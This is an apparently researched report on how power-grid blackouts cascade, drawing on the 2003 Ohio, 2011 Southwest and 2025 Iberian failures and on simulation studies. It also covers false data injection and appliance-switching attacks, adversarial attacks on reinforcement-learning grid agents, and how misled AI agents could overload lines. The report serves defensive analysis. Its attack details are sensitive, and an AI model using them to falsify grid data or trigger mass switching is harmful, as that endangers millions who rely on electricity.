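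Small devices can disturb the grid when many of them act together. A home battery that can charge or discharge at 5 kW changes the balance of supply and demand by 10 kW when it switches from full charging to full discharging. If 5,000 such batteries behind one substation did this at once, the change would be 50 MW, which might overload a transformer. If 380,000 did so across a region, the change would be 3,800 MW, the same size as the Virginia event of 2026, and it would also leave too much supply for the remaining demand.

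That calculation illustrates scale and does not describe a recorded event. It assumes that one company controls all the batteries and that they all respond fully within seconds. The danger comes as much from the batteries responding at once as from the total change. Spread over half an hour, the same change would average about 127 MW a minute, and the grid's normal controls would have much more time to follow it.

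The Virginia data centres had many owners but responded together because their controls reacted to the same voltage dips. An aggregator's agent that received a false price, frequency or voltage reading could have a similar effect by sending the same command to every battery it manages. Local inverter settings and the limits in customers' contracts might block part of the command. The idea that agents on distribution networks could disturb the bulk grid in this way is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

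### How researchers simulate cascades

Nobody can test a cascade on a working grid, so most of what researchers know comes from past blackouts and computer models. The most common models are quasi-steady-state models, which treat a cascade as a series of snapshots. Like the simulator that Meng and colleagues used to train their agent, they remove overloaded lines and recalculate the flows. Some remove only the most overloaded line at each step. If the grid splits into islands, the model may reduce generation or demand in each island until the two match. The model repeats these steps until no line is overloaded.

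*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) gives a six-node example, shown here in megawatts to make it easier to follow. A city needs 2,400 MW and generates 600 MW itself. Four power stations produce 360 MW each, and each has a direct line to the city with an emergency limit of 500 MW. A fifth station also produces 360 MW but reaches the city only through the other four, over a connecting line to each with a limit of 100 MW. Before the failure, each direct line carries 450 MW and each connecting line carries 90 MW.

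Suppose one direct line fails. The station at its end has to send its 360 MW over its connecting line, which can carry only 100 MW. That line fails, and the station is cut off. The fifth station then has three connecting lines left for its 360 MW, which puts 120 MW on each, so these fail too. The remaining direct lines stay within their limits, and the cascade ends with the city 720 MW short.

If the five stations had each produced 280 MW and the city had generated the rest, the three connecting lines would have carried 93 MW each. With this moderate difference in loading, the cascade would have stopped after the first station, with a loss of 280 MW, less than half the size of the original outage.

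*Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) applies the method to storm damage. In its simulations, losing one line to wind led to an average of 8.6 further line outages, about 5% of the lines that the wind had left intact. Losing the most dangerous line caused 23 further outages on average and a loss of 176 MW of demand. These figures probably overstate the spread, because the model disconnects every overloaded line and doesn't include any response by operators.

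The best-known model of this family is OPA, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSerc and the University of Alaska. It combines overload cascades with the grid's changes over the years, as demand grows and engineers strengthen lines that have failed. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) notes that researchers have validated it against real data.

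Models that use the linear power-flow equations cannot show a voltage cascade. More detailed models include voltage, but they need extra assumptions when their equations have no solution, which may be exactly when voltage collapses. All quasi-steady-state models also assume that the grid settles before the next outage, an assumption Dai and colleagues consider unreliable on grids with little inertia. *Cascading Failure Mitigation via Transmission Switching* defends the linear models by arguing that cascades always begin with overloads that linear equations can describe. The 2026 event in Virginia suggests that this claim is too strong, because demand there disappeared in response to voltage.

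Dynamic models instead simulate the generators, their controls and the relays in small time steps, so they can show frequency swings, voltage collapse and the exact order in which relays act. They take far longer to run and need data that utilities often don't have, such as relay settings and how customers' equipment responds to low voltage.

Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, found that the simple and dynamic models tended to give similar results for the early stages of a cascade but substantially different results later. The dynamic model's results also depended heavily on how it represented customers' demand. A simple model may therefore be good enough to find which wrong action would overload the next few lines, but its estimate of the final blackout deserves much less confidence.

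### Why some outages are very large

Most outages are small, but large ones happen more often than familiar statistical patterns would suggest. Researchers describe this as a heavy tail. For the number of customers affected, S, the probability of an outage larger than x is roughly

P(S > x) ≈ Cx^(−α)

when x is large, with C and α constant. Nesti and colleagues use a value of 1.37 for α in several simulations. With that value, outages above a million customers would be about 23 times rarer than outages above 100,000. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 100,000, they would be about 8,000 times rarer.

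One explanation is that failures multiply. If each outage causes λ further outages on average, a single failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − λ) outages, counting itself. The total is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. As λ approaches 1, very long cascades become much more common. Supporters of the OPA model argue that grids drift towards this point by themselves, a process called self-organised criticality, because growing demand uses up spare capacity and utilities add only enough to fix the latest problem.

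The evidence for it is mixed. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) says there is too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves this way. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes a self-organising model that produced an exponential distribution, with no heavy tail.

Nesti and colleagues trace the heavy tail in blackout sizes to the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, and when a grid splits, the shortage in an island depends mainly on the largest city in it. City sizes and blackout sizes in the United States have similar tails. In simulations of the German grid, between 90% and 98% of blackouts involved only one separation that cut off demand, depending on how heavily loaded the lines were. This result fits the city explanation better than it fits a long chain of small losses. But the German model was too small to reproduce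 the heavy tail, so the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from the US data, the mathematics and simulations of artificial grids.

Average losses are a poor guide to the risk from a wrong action. An agent could make a mistake many times without harm, in testing or on a real grid, and then make the same mistake on a line that a large city depends on.

### RAND's simulations of operators with AI

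A cascade can also depend on how separate operators respond to each other. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, used game theory to study this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). In their model, some players decide how much power to generate and others decide how much demand to serve. All of them lose if the two totals don't match. The model adds up the players' results to measure the whole system's performance.

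The players take turns, and each chooses an action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u(a) is the benefit to that player, T sets how strongly the player prefers better actions, and the sum covers every available action. Good actions are more likely, but bad ones remain possible. If T·u is 5 lower for one action than for another, the player is about 150 times less likely to choose it. Over 1,000 turns, the bad action would still probably come up several times.

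Players with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could only make small changes to what they were already doing. The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve players of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting. With few AI players, performance improved and stayed good. With more, it improved faster at first, but more runs later slipped to a much worse level, and runs that settled there did not recover. An AI player could make one very bad move that the next player often couldn't compensate for.

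Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that acted more often, kept a more reliable connection or picked the best action more consistently, but none of these caused the slip. When they limited all players to small changes, the system became stable but ended at a lower level than it reached with only a few AI players.

The study's model cannot represent an overloaded line or a cascade, and its players with AI simply have more options and use no learned model. A later RAND article is therefore misleading when it describes the study as thousands of simulations of "a working power grid". The working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and its authors could not fully reproduce the earlier results they built on. It provides little evidence of how likely AI agents are to cause a blackout, but it gives a plausible reason to limit the size of any single action, since other operators can correct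 a small mistake more easily than a large one.

### Water, telecoms and gas

A long blackout affects other services as their reserves run out. Water companies need electricity for pumps and treatment works, although water in raised tanks can keep taps running for a while. Mobile-phone masts and telephone exchanges usually have batteries, and important sites have generators that need fuel deliveries.

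Telecoms and gas failures can also make the blackout worse. If a utility's communication links lose power, its control centre loses measurements and the ability to operate switches remotely, so crews have to travel to substations. Some gas pipelines use electric compressors. If these stop, pressure can fall at gas-fired power stations, which then produce less electricity when the grid is already short of power. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping compressors off the list of customers that relays disconnect when frequency falls, but they have to know which connections supply the compressors.

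## Blackouts in which operators had a wrong picture of the grid

Missing and outdated data have contributed to large blackouts without any attacker or AI agent. In blackouts in 2003 and 2011, operators did not know that their grid had become insecure, according to official investigations. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal only partly fits this pattern, because its main cause was poor voltage control. None of the published findings cover what an AI agent would have done with the same data, so any claim about that is an inference.

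### 14 August 2003: the regional estimator

At 15:05 on 14 August 2003, the grid around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible outages, according to modelling by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. An hour later, failures there set off the largest blackout in North American history. The utility FirstEnergy ran that part of the grid. MISO, a regional coordinator for 37 control areas, was supposed to warn FirstEnergy of danger.

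MISO's trouble began with a wrong switch record, like the one in the three-bus grid. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a solution with too large an error, because its records showed a line in Indiana as in service when it was out. An analyst corrected the record and had a good solution by 13:00. But while looking for the problem, he had turned off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

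MISO staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the timer, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and disconnected at 14:02, and its status did not reach the estimator automatically either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but an operator wrongly told him it was in service. The operator phoned PJM, which oversaw the line, at about 15:29 and learned that it was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41. Both tools were back on automatic at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

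The Stuart–Atlanta line had almost no effect on flows around Cleveland. It mattered only because one wrong record left MISO without an estimate for the region. The data check worked, since the large error showed that the records and the readings disagreed. A cross-check by phone resolved the disagreement, and MISO had contingency analysis running 12 minutes later. The same call at 14:40 would probably have restored the analysis before the first Cleveland line failed.

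### The silent alarm failure

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. It had stalled on one event, and new data piled up behind it. Nothing was set up to warn operators that the alarms had failed. SCADA mostly kept collecting valid readings and sending them to MISO and to AEP, a neighbouring utility. FirstEnergy's operators heard no alarms and assumed nothing was wrong.

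At 14:41 the main server running the alarm software failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed within 3 seconds, sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Several paper charts drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. If they had, they would have learned that the alarms had failed just three minutes after the first major line went out. Instead, they found out at 15:42, when an operator told them.

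### Three lines and many phone calls

Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three 345,000-volt lines when each touched a tree that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. The table lists the main events and the cross-checks that could have revealed them.

| Time | Event | Cross-check available |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line opens and recloses | AEP phoned about it at 14:32. FirstEnergy had no alarm for an event that AEP had seen, which was a clue that the alarms had failed |
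| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails at 44% of its rating | MISO received the breaker readings, but its staff had to look up which line they belonged to |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again, with confirmation from a relay | FirstEnergy could have sent someone to check the relay at its own end |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% of its rating | MISO phoned at 15:36 to warn what would happen if this line failed. Its flow reading should have shown that it already had |
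| 15:35–15:46 | The Perry nuclear plant phones three times about voltage spikes | Operators could have compared these calls with the others |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good at 93% of its emergency rating | AEP phoned at 15:45, and FirstEnergy finally checked the breakers |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew reports a fault but names the wrong line | The line they named was still carrying power, so an operator could have asked for the exact location |
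| 15:56 | PJM phones about an overload on the Sammis–Star line | The two companies could have compared their ratings for the line |

FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared these clues with one another. Some sat across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and the control room had no wall map of the grid. After the call at 15:19, even AEP began to doubt its own evidence and treated the relay record as a "fluke".

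The last call in the table revealed that control rooms were using different limits for the same line. FirstEnergy's records gave the Sammis–Star line an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA (a unit that combines active and reactive power), while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076 MVA. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been 8% below FirstEnergy's limit but 12% above the limit the others used. The Task Force could not determine why the figures differed.

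Prompt warnings would have helped, but the problem would still have been hard. NERC's rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after an outage, but the second line failed 26 minutes after the first. The trees were still there, so FirstEnergy probably could not have put the failed lines back into service, and its remaining option was to disconnect customers.

### The point of no return

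With three large lines out, power shifted to the 138,000-volt network below them, where sixteen lines eventually failed, beginning at 15:39. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected Sammis–Star, the last large line bringing power into the area from the south-east. The relay had measured the current and voltage correctly, but the current was so high and the voltage so low that, under its settings, it responded to a heavy overload as if it were a distant short circuit.

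The Task Force considers the cascade unstoppable after this point. It calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand would have kept the line in service and averted the blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand but only about one-fortieth of what the blackout cut off. FirstEnergy did not attempt such a cut, though elsewhere the Task Force warns that even a large one might have been too late by 15:46, when operators were only beginning to understand the situation.

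By 16:13, more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had disconnected. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand in an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### An agent in the Ohio control rooms

An AI agent that relied on FirstEnergy's alarms would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong, as the operators did. An agent that read the SCADA values directly might have done better, because those values were mostly valid. It could have seen the flow on the Harding–Chamberlin line fall to zero at 15:05 without an alarm. It could then have run FirstEnergy's contingency analysis, which the operators had but did not consult. It is unclear whether the analysis would have worked, because the Task Force could not establish whether the program was receiving up-to-date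 records.

At MISO, an agent would have had no valid current estimate for most of the afternoon. The risk is that it would have used the last good one, from about 13:00. That estimate still showed Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator near Cleveland that disconnected at 13:31, in service, along with all the lines that failed later. The agent could have used it to produce a detailed and confident N−1 study that no longer matched the actual grid.

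At 15:35 AEP, not knowing that the Hanna–Juniper line had already failed, asked PJM to reduce scheduled power transfers by 350 MW to relieve the Star–South Canton line. The Task Force found that this would have made little difference, because most of the power on that line was going to local customers. An agent with the same outdated model might well have made the same mistake.

These inferences suggest that an agent's access to data would have mattered more than its reasoning. In 2003, several control rooms had accurate readings, and anyone who compared them could have found the errors. An attacker who falsified the shared readings could have prevented that comparison from revealing the errors.

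### 8 September 2011: the view stopped at the border

On 8 September 2011, a 500,000-volt line in the US Southwest short-circuited and disconnected during maintenance work. Under the N−1 rule, the grid should have survived the loss of a single line. Instead, an 11-minute disturbance left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012).

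*September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* (Mirheydar, 2012) explains that the line's power shifted to lower-voltage networks that ran alongside it. Voltage fell and equipment overloaded. Lines, generators and blocks of customers then disconnected, and an automatic scheme cut connections between regions. According to NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event*, the entire San Diego area lost power, some customers for up to 12 hours. Sewage pumping stations stopped, and spills closed beaches.

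Investigators attributed the failure largely to each company's limited view of the grid beyond its own network. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists their main findings. Companies planned the next day with outdated models of neighbouring networks and lacked a real-time view of them. They did not consistently recognise that equipment below 100,000 volts could affect the main grid. They had also failed to set valid operating limits or to study how their automatic protection schemes would interact.

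An incomplete model can hide a danger even when every reading is correct. Suppose the loss of a large line would push 120 MW onto a neighbour's smaller line that can carry only 100 MW. If the operator's model leaves out the smaller line, contingency analysis will not show the overload. Electricity Forum's *FERC-NERC blackout report calls for improved planning* summarises the staff's conclusion that the grid was already insecure before the line failed, because of poor planning and a limited view of actual conditions.

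An agent with the same models would probably have reported that the grid was secure. A residual test would not have helped with the next-day studies, because they start from forecasts and there are no measurements to compare. Once the line failed, a language-model agent as fast as GridMind could have run several studies in 11 minutes, but none would have shown an overload on a line missing from the model. To do better than the operators, the agent would have needed data from neighbouring grids, or an instruction to leave a larger safety margin where data were missing. This too is an inference.

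### 28 April 2025: Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel concluded that many factors had combined to cause the blackout. The summary does not list false measurements or cyberattacks among them.

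As voltage rose, protection systems disconnected generators. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), give the sequence. The grid lost 355 MW of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 all of Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to support frequency, but this could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage, because voltage tends to rise further when demand drops.

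The panel found several weaknesses in voltage control. Spain allowed up to 435,000 volts on its 400,000-volt network, compared with 420,000 in Portugal, which left little room before generators began to disconnect. Conventional generators were supposed to help by absorbing reactive power, but some absorbed less than required, and Spanish rules did not specify how quickly generators had to respond. Generators also faced no financial consequence for missing their targets.

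Many renewable plants did not respond to voltage, because they operated at a fixed power factor, which keeps active and reactive power in a constant ratio. Suppose such a plant produces 100 MW of active power and absorbs 20 Mvar of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 40 MW, it will absorb only 8 Mvar, even when voltage is too high and the grid needs it to absorb more.

Operators could also lower voltage with shunt reactors, which they had to connect manually. They had disconnected some earlier, when voltage was low during oscillations, which are repeated swings in power and voltage across the grid. Measures that calmed the oscillations then raised voltage again, though it stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to connect the rest.

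Protection settings made the problem worse. The panel found that many differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. When a generator that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

Small generators added to the disturbance by disconnecting. The panel could only estimate the output lost from units below 1 MW, such as household solar panels, and its slides cite disconnections reported by one inverter company. Inverters could disconnect because of high local voltage even when transmission voltage was acceptable, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Local networks then drew more power from the transmission grid, which reduced the load on some transmission lines, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

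Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists poor visibility of small generators among the systemic failures, along with voltage control and protection settings. Poor visibility is the closest the Iberian blackout comes to a problem of missing data. Even with a perfect view of every solar panel, operators would still have had reactors that took too long to connect and power stations that did not respond to voltage, so better data alone might not have prevented the blackout.

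An agent with the operators' data would probably have seen voltage within the permitted range until shortly before the collapse. If it had assumed that every generator's protection met the requirements, it would have overestimated the remaining margin. The lines to France and Morocco opened 24 seconds after the first generators disconnected, which would have been too soon for a language-model agent to respond. A simple automatic control that connected reactors when voltage rose might have been more useful.

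The panel found that when plants with a fixed power factor changed their output rapidly, voltage changed rapidly too, sometimes by as much as when equipment was switched in or out. Even with correct readings, an agent that cut solar output to relieve an overloaded line could have raised voltage enough to cause a problem if its model ignored this effect. This is an inference from the panel's findings, which do not mention AI agents.

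### The reforms that followed

After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force's main recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time, and the US Energy Policy Act of 2005 created a system of enforceable ones.

Other recommendations addressed the failures in Ohio. The Task Force called for annual independent tests of control-room software and for shared hotlines, so that a warning would reach every company involved at once. It also wanted companies to tell each other about important unplanned outages quickly, for example within 15 minutes. Some had been updating the shared outage database only once a day. By the final report in April 2004, MISO's estimator and contingency analysis were fully operating. In August, the Task Force's leaders published a report on progress and the major challenges that remained,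 according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004).

One of the challenges the Task Force described was that companies in the eastern grid had no consistent way to see conditions beyond their own areas. Seven years later, in 2011, investigators found a similar gap in the Southwest. According to *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, a page from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, the 2011 inquiry produced 27 recommendations, including sharing more data in real time, studying the effects of equipment below 100,000 volts and reviewing relay settings.

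The Iberian panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the causes of the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). They cover permitted voltage ranges, generators' response to voltage, and protection settings, including those of small units. The panel also wants emergency systems that can handle rapid changes in voltage. It considers the technology ready but says regulations will have to change. Spain has already introduced several measures.

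In 2004 the Task Force also recommended satellite-timed recorders because its investigators had struggled to put thousands of events in order. According to Digital Substation, Spain and Portugal still had too few phasor measurement units in 2025 for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout. Digital Substation calls for more of these units and for automatic detection of oscillations.

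## How much damage false data could do on its own

In the blackouts of 2003 and 2011, wrong or missing data kept operators from seeing a danger until lines failed. Researchers disagree about whether falsified measurements alone could cause such a blackout on a large, well-run grid. False data has overloaded lines in simulations, but in the most detailed of these, the attacker needed the operator's own software, control of readings across almost half the grid, and a line failure at the right moment.

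### Simulations in which false data overloads lines

One kind of false data, called load redistribution, can make a busy line look lightly loaded, so dispatch software sends more power over it. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 study by Liang, Sankar and Kosut in which this caused actual overloads in simulation. The software in that study chose the cheapest generation that kept each line within its normal limit. The paper also cites 2019 work by Che, Liu and colleagues in which false data led to a sequence of outages.

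*Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a more realistic test. It used an invented grid of 2,000 buses laid out over Texas, with software that ran contingency analysis and adjusted generators to satisfy the N−1 rule. False data could still cause overloads, but only after another component had failed.

In one case in the 2020 paper, such an attack hid every possible overload from the operator's contingency analysis. In reality, the loss of one particular line would have pushed another to 112% of its short-term limit and overloaded four more. Like the five-line corridor after the agent's switching, the grid looked normal but had no margin for the next failure.

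An attacker could wait for that failure. If the critical line failed once every two years on average, false data that lasted a week would have about a 1% chance of coinciding with a failure, and a higher chance during a storm.

Learned agents may also cope badly once a line is out. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a program trained to attack three simulated grids run by reinforcement-learning agents. In most runs a single attack caused a blackout, whereas random attacks typically caused no overloads. *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes what appears to be the same work and adds that the program learned which line disconnections did the most damage. The attacks disconnected lines rather than falsifying readings, so they show only what might follow a wrong switching action.

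### Why an N−1 grid resists false data

The margin that protects a grid from equipment failures also protects it from false data. Suppose two lines, each rated at 100 MW, feed a town. The N−1 rule limits their combined flow to 100 MW, so that either line could carry it all if the other failed. With both lines in service, they would be overloaded only if the town drew more than 200 MW while the sensor data showed 100 MW, so an attacker would have to hide more than half of the real flow. If the attacker hid only a tenth, the real flow could reach 111 MW, which would cause an overload only if one line failed and the other had to carry it all.

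Chu and colleagues found the same pattern on the 2,000-bus grid, which has 3,210 lines and transformers and 432 generators. They began with an attacker who expected the grid to use the simple dispatch software from the earlier studies. At peak load, this attacker targeted the busiest piece of equipment, a transformer at 77% of its rating, and calculated that false data would overload it, but the actual flow didn't change.

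Making the flow through that transformer look smaller did not change the dispatch. The N−1 limits were already constraining the dispatch elsewhere on the grid, and the transformer was below its limit both in normal operation and after every simulated outage. Attacks on the other four of the five busiest lines and transformers had similar results. Simple dispatch software would have loaded the transformer up to its limit, then sent more power through it when false data made the flow look smaller.

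Chu and colleagues considered an attacker who knew everything about the operator's software, including its reserve rules and the limits it applied after an outage. They tested the 25 cases in which contingency analysis put a line or transformer above 90% of its short-term limit. By changing load readings by up to 10%, the attacker could cause an overload in 8 of these cases, but only after a specific outage. Most of the overloads exceeded the limit by less than 10%. Without an outage, they found no way to overload the five busiest lines and transformers, even when they let the load readings change by 90%.

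These attacks also needed many meters. In one, the attacker had to control the measurements around more than 800 buses to change the estimated state at 250 load buses. In the 300-bus grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter studied, 10 meters were usually enough to falsify one number in the estimate. Falsifying a number is evidently much easier than overloading a line on a grid with N−1 margins.

Chu and colleagues add that an attacker able to break a chosen line could break several and would not need false data. They also argue that a slightly overloaded line takes time to heat up, which gives operators time to deal with the outage. The second argument is weaker because the same false data may hide the overload from operators.

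The result depends on the grid actually having its N−1 margin. No line or transformer on the simulated grid was above 90% of its rating in normal operation, and the study covers only one invented network. Real grids sometimes lose their margin without anyone noticing, as the Southwest did in 2011. False data might do more harm then, although the attacker would have to know that the margin was gone.

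### The dispute over household devices

A second debate is about what happens after a wrong action has changed demand. *BlackIoT* simulated attackers who took over internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switched them all at once. It warned of local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. The effect on the grid would be similar if an aggregator's agent acted on false data and sent one command to every customer's devices, although the simulations involved no false meter readings.

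It found that a 1% rise in demand, about 210 MW, led to 263 line failures and affected 86% of the load in a model of the Polish grid in the summer of 2008. In a simplified model of the western North American grid, a 30% rise disconnected every generator.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated these attacks on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. They added the protection equipment that *BlackIoT* had left out, and none of the attacks caused a complete blackout.

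| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Protection that acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise (823 MW) | About 822,000 | None | Frequency fell to 59.875 hertz, with no new overloads |
| 10% rise (8,227 MW) | Over 8 million | Relays disconnected 5% of demand | Line flows returned roughly to their starting level |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Relays disconnected up to 25% of demand | Parts of the grid ran at different frequencies |
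| 30% fall | About 24 million | Relays disconnected 25% of generation | Frequency returned close to 60 hertz |

Low-frequency relays explain much of the difference. In a simulation of a standard 9-bus test grid without these relays, a 15% rise in demand disconnected all three generators. When the simulation included them, the relays disconnected 15% of demand in two steps, all three generators stayed connected, and the overloaded line returned to within its rating.

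The treatment of overloaded lines matters too. The *BlackIoT* simulations removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded its rating, but a real relay waits. Huang and colleagues calculated the wait in seconds as

T = 0.05 × 0.14 / ((I/I_th)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the current and I_th is the relay's threshold, which they set at twice the line's limit. A line at 220% of its limit would disconnect after about 3.7 seconds and one at 300% after 0.9 seconds. A line at 150% would stay in service. With these settings, the relay would not respond to the 12% overload in the Texas simulation, although a hot line could still sag into a tree.

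Huang and colleagues also doubt that the Polish model met the N−1 rule. Texas, for comparison, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together. One percent of its peak demand was about 700 MW, and a grid that can lose 2,700 MW of generation should survive a rise in demand of that size.

Even a contained attack can cause a serious outage. In the 10% case, the relays would cut off about 4,100 MW of customers while the rest of the grid kept running. Huang and colleagues set a high threshold for a system blackout, which would take days to recover from.

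One of their results is less reassuring than they suggest. They simulated an attacker who first raised demand and then cut it sharply, and frequency levelled off at about 61.7 hertz. They point out that this is below the 61.8 hertz at which generators disconnect immediately. But under the settings in the same paper, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds at 61.6 hertz, so the grid would have had half a minute to bring frequency below that level.

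The study also omits distance relays, which use current and voltage to estimate how far away a fault is. In 2003, one of these relays responded to an overload on the Sammis–Star line as if it were a short circuit. The study spreads the extra demand evenly across the grid, but in *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) argue that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could do more damage by choosing when and where to act. Cardenas also worked on the earlier study, which this paper refines.

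In the Virginia event of July 2026, nearly 4% of PJM's demand, concentrated in one area, disappeared within about a minute, and the wider grid kept operating. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings, but it was a single event, nobody had timed it to do the most harm, and operators had correct data.

### What an agent could change

False data could undermine one of the two reassuring results. Huang and colleagues assume that the grid has its N−1 margin when demand jumps, but Chu and colleagues show that false data can remove that margin without the operator knowing. Neither study tests the two together, so nobody knows how much worse a sudden change in demand would be on a grid that only appeared secure.

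The damage false data could do on its own may depend most on whether the agent can switch lines. In the Texas simulation, false data could affect the grid only through the output of generators, so the attacker also needed a line to fail. An agent that can switch lines could disconnect that line itself, for maintenance or to relieve congestion. In the worst case that Chu and colleagues describe, the agent would then see every line within its limits while one was actually at 112% of its short-term limit, or about 29% above its normal rating. An agent that also required the grid to survive another outage after the switching might well refuse to switch the line, because the false data would have to hide much more.

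The operating margin could also shrink as utilities use optimisation software to move more power over existing lines. If agents do this by rearranging the network while fully following the N−1 rule, the protection that Chu and colleagues found should largely remain. If utilities instead let agents rely on quick corrections after a fault, without keeping spare capacity beforehand, a smaller falsification could cause an overload, and the correction would depend on the false data.

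Delays currently protect the grid. Large generators take minutes to change output, and the dispatch software in the Texas study could adjust them only by the amount they could change in 15 minutes. An agent that controls batteries doesn't have this limit and could cause the sudden change that Huang and colleagues had to assume. Speed can also help, because an agent with correct data might relieve an overload before the line sagged.

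The value of human doubt as a safeguard is harder to judge. An operator might find it odd that hundreds of load readings had shifted by up to 10% in a pattern that happened to suit a new dispatch, and might phone someone before acting. But operators in 2003 missed several such clues, whereas the Claude models in Xia's tests often did check their data. Replacing a person with an agent could therefore weaken or strengthen this safeguard.

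The relays that contained the damage in Huang and colleagues' simulations do not depend on SCADA data, so an agent would not weaken them unless a utility gave it authority over their settings.

Apart from Xia's tests of the Claude models, the evidence behind these inferences comes from studies and events that involved no AI agent.

### Studies of the whole chain

A brief literature search in late 2026 found no study that traces false readings past a grid's data checks, through an AI agent's decision, to a cascade in a simulator. Xia comes closest, but the harm in that experiment is voltage outside the permitted range, not failures spreading from one piece of equipment to the next.

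Bahi and Masrur also measured voltage, but the meters in their simulation gave correct readings. Chen and colleagues warned that a line-switching agent misled by false data could overload lines and cause cascading failure. But neither they nor Tjhay and colleagues, who ran similar tests, put the altered readings through a state estimator, and the published scores do not show how outages spread. Broda-Milian and colleagues inferred the risk of a blackout from one building's electricity use.

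Most of the components for a fuller experiment already exist. Researchers could put an agent with switching authority on Chu and colleagues' grid, give it the false data that Chu and colleagues designed, and pass its actions to an outage simulator like Huang and colleagues'. Until someone does this, the probability of a cascade through this route remains unmeasured, even for a simulated grid.

### Attacks on real grids

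In the best-known attacks on power grids, the attackers took control of equipment. On 23 December 2015, intruders gained access to the SCADA systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies. According to Huang and colleagues, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours, and about 225,000 customers lost power. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut off part of Kyiv for over an hour, and investigators concluded that the attackers had used more advanced malware. Huang and colleagues mention no false readings in their short account of the two attacks. The outages were local, and neither attack set off a cascade across the country.

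In Poland, attackers set out to destroy equipment and data. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to its distribution company. The companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attempt to destroy data.

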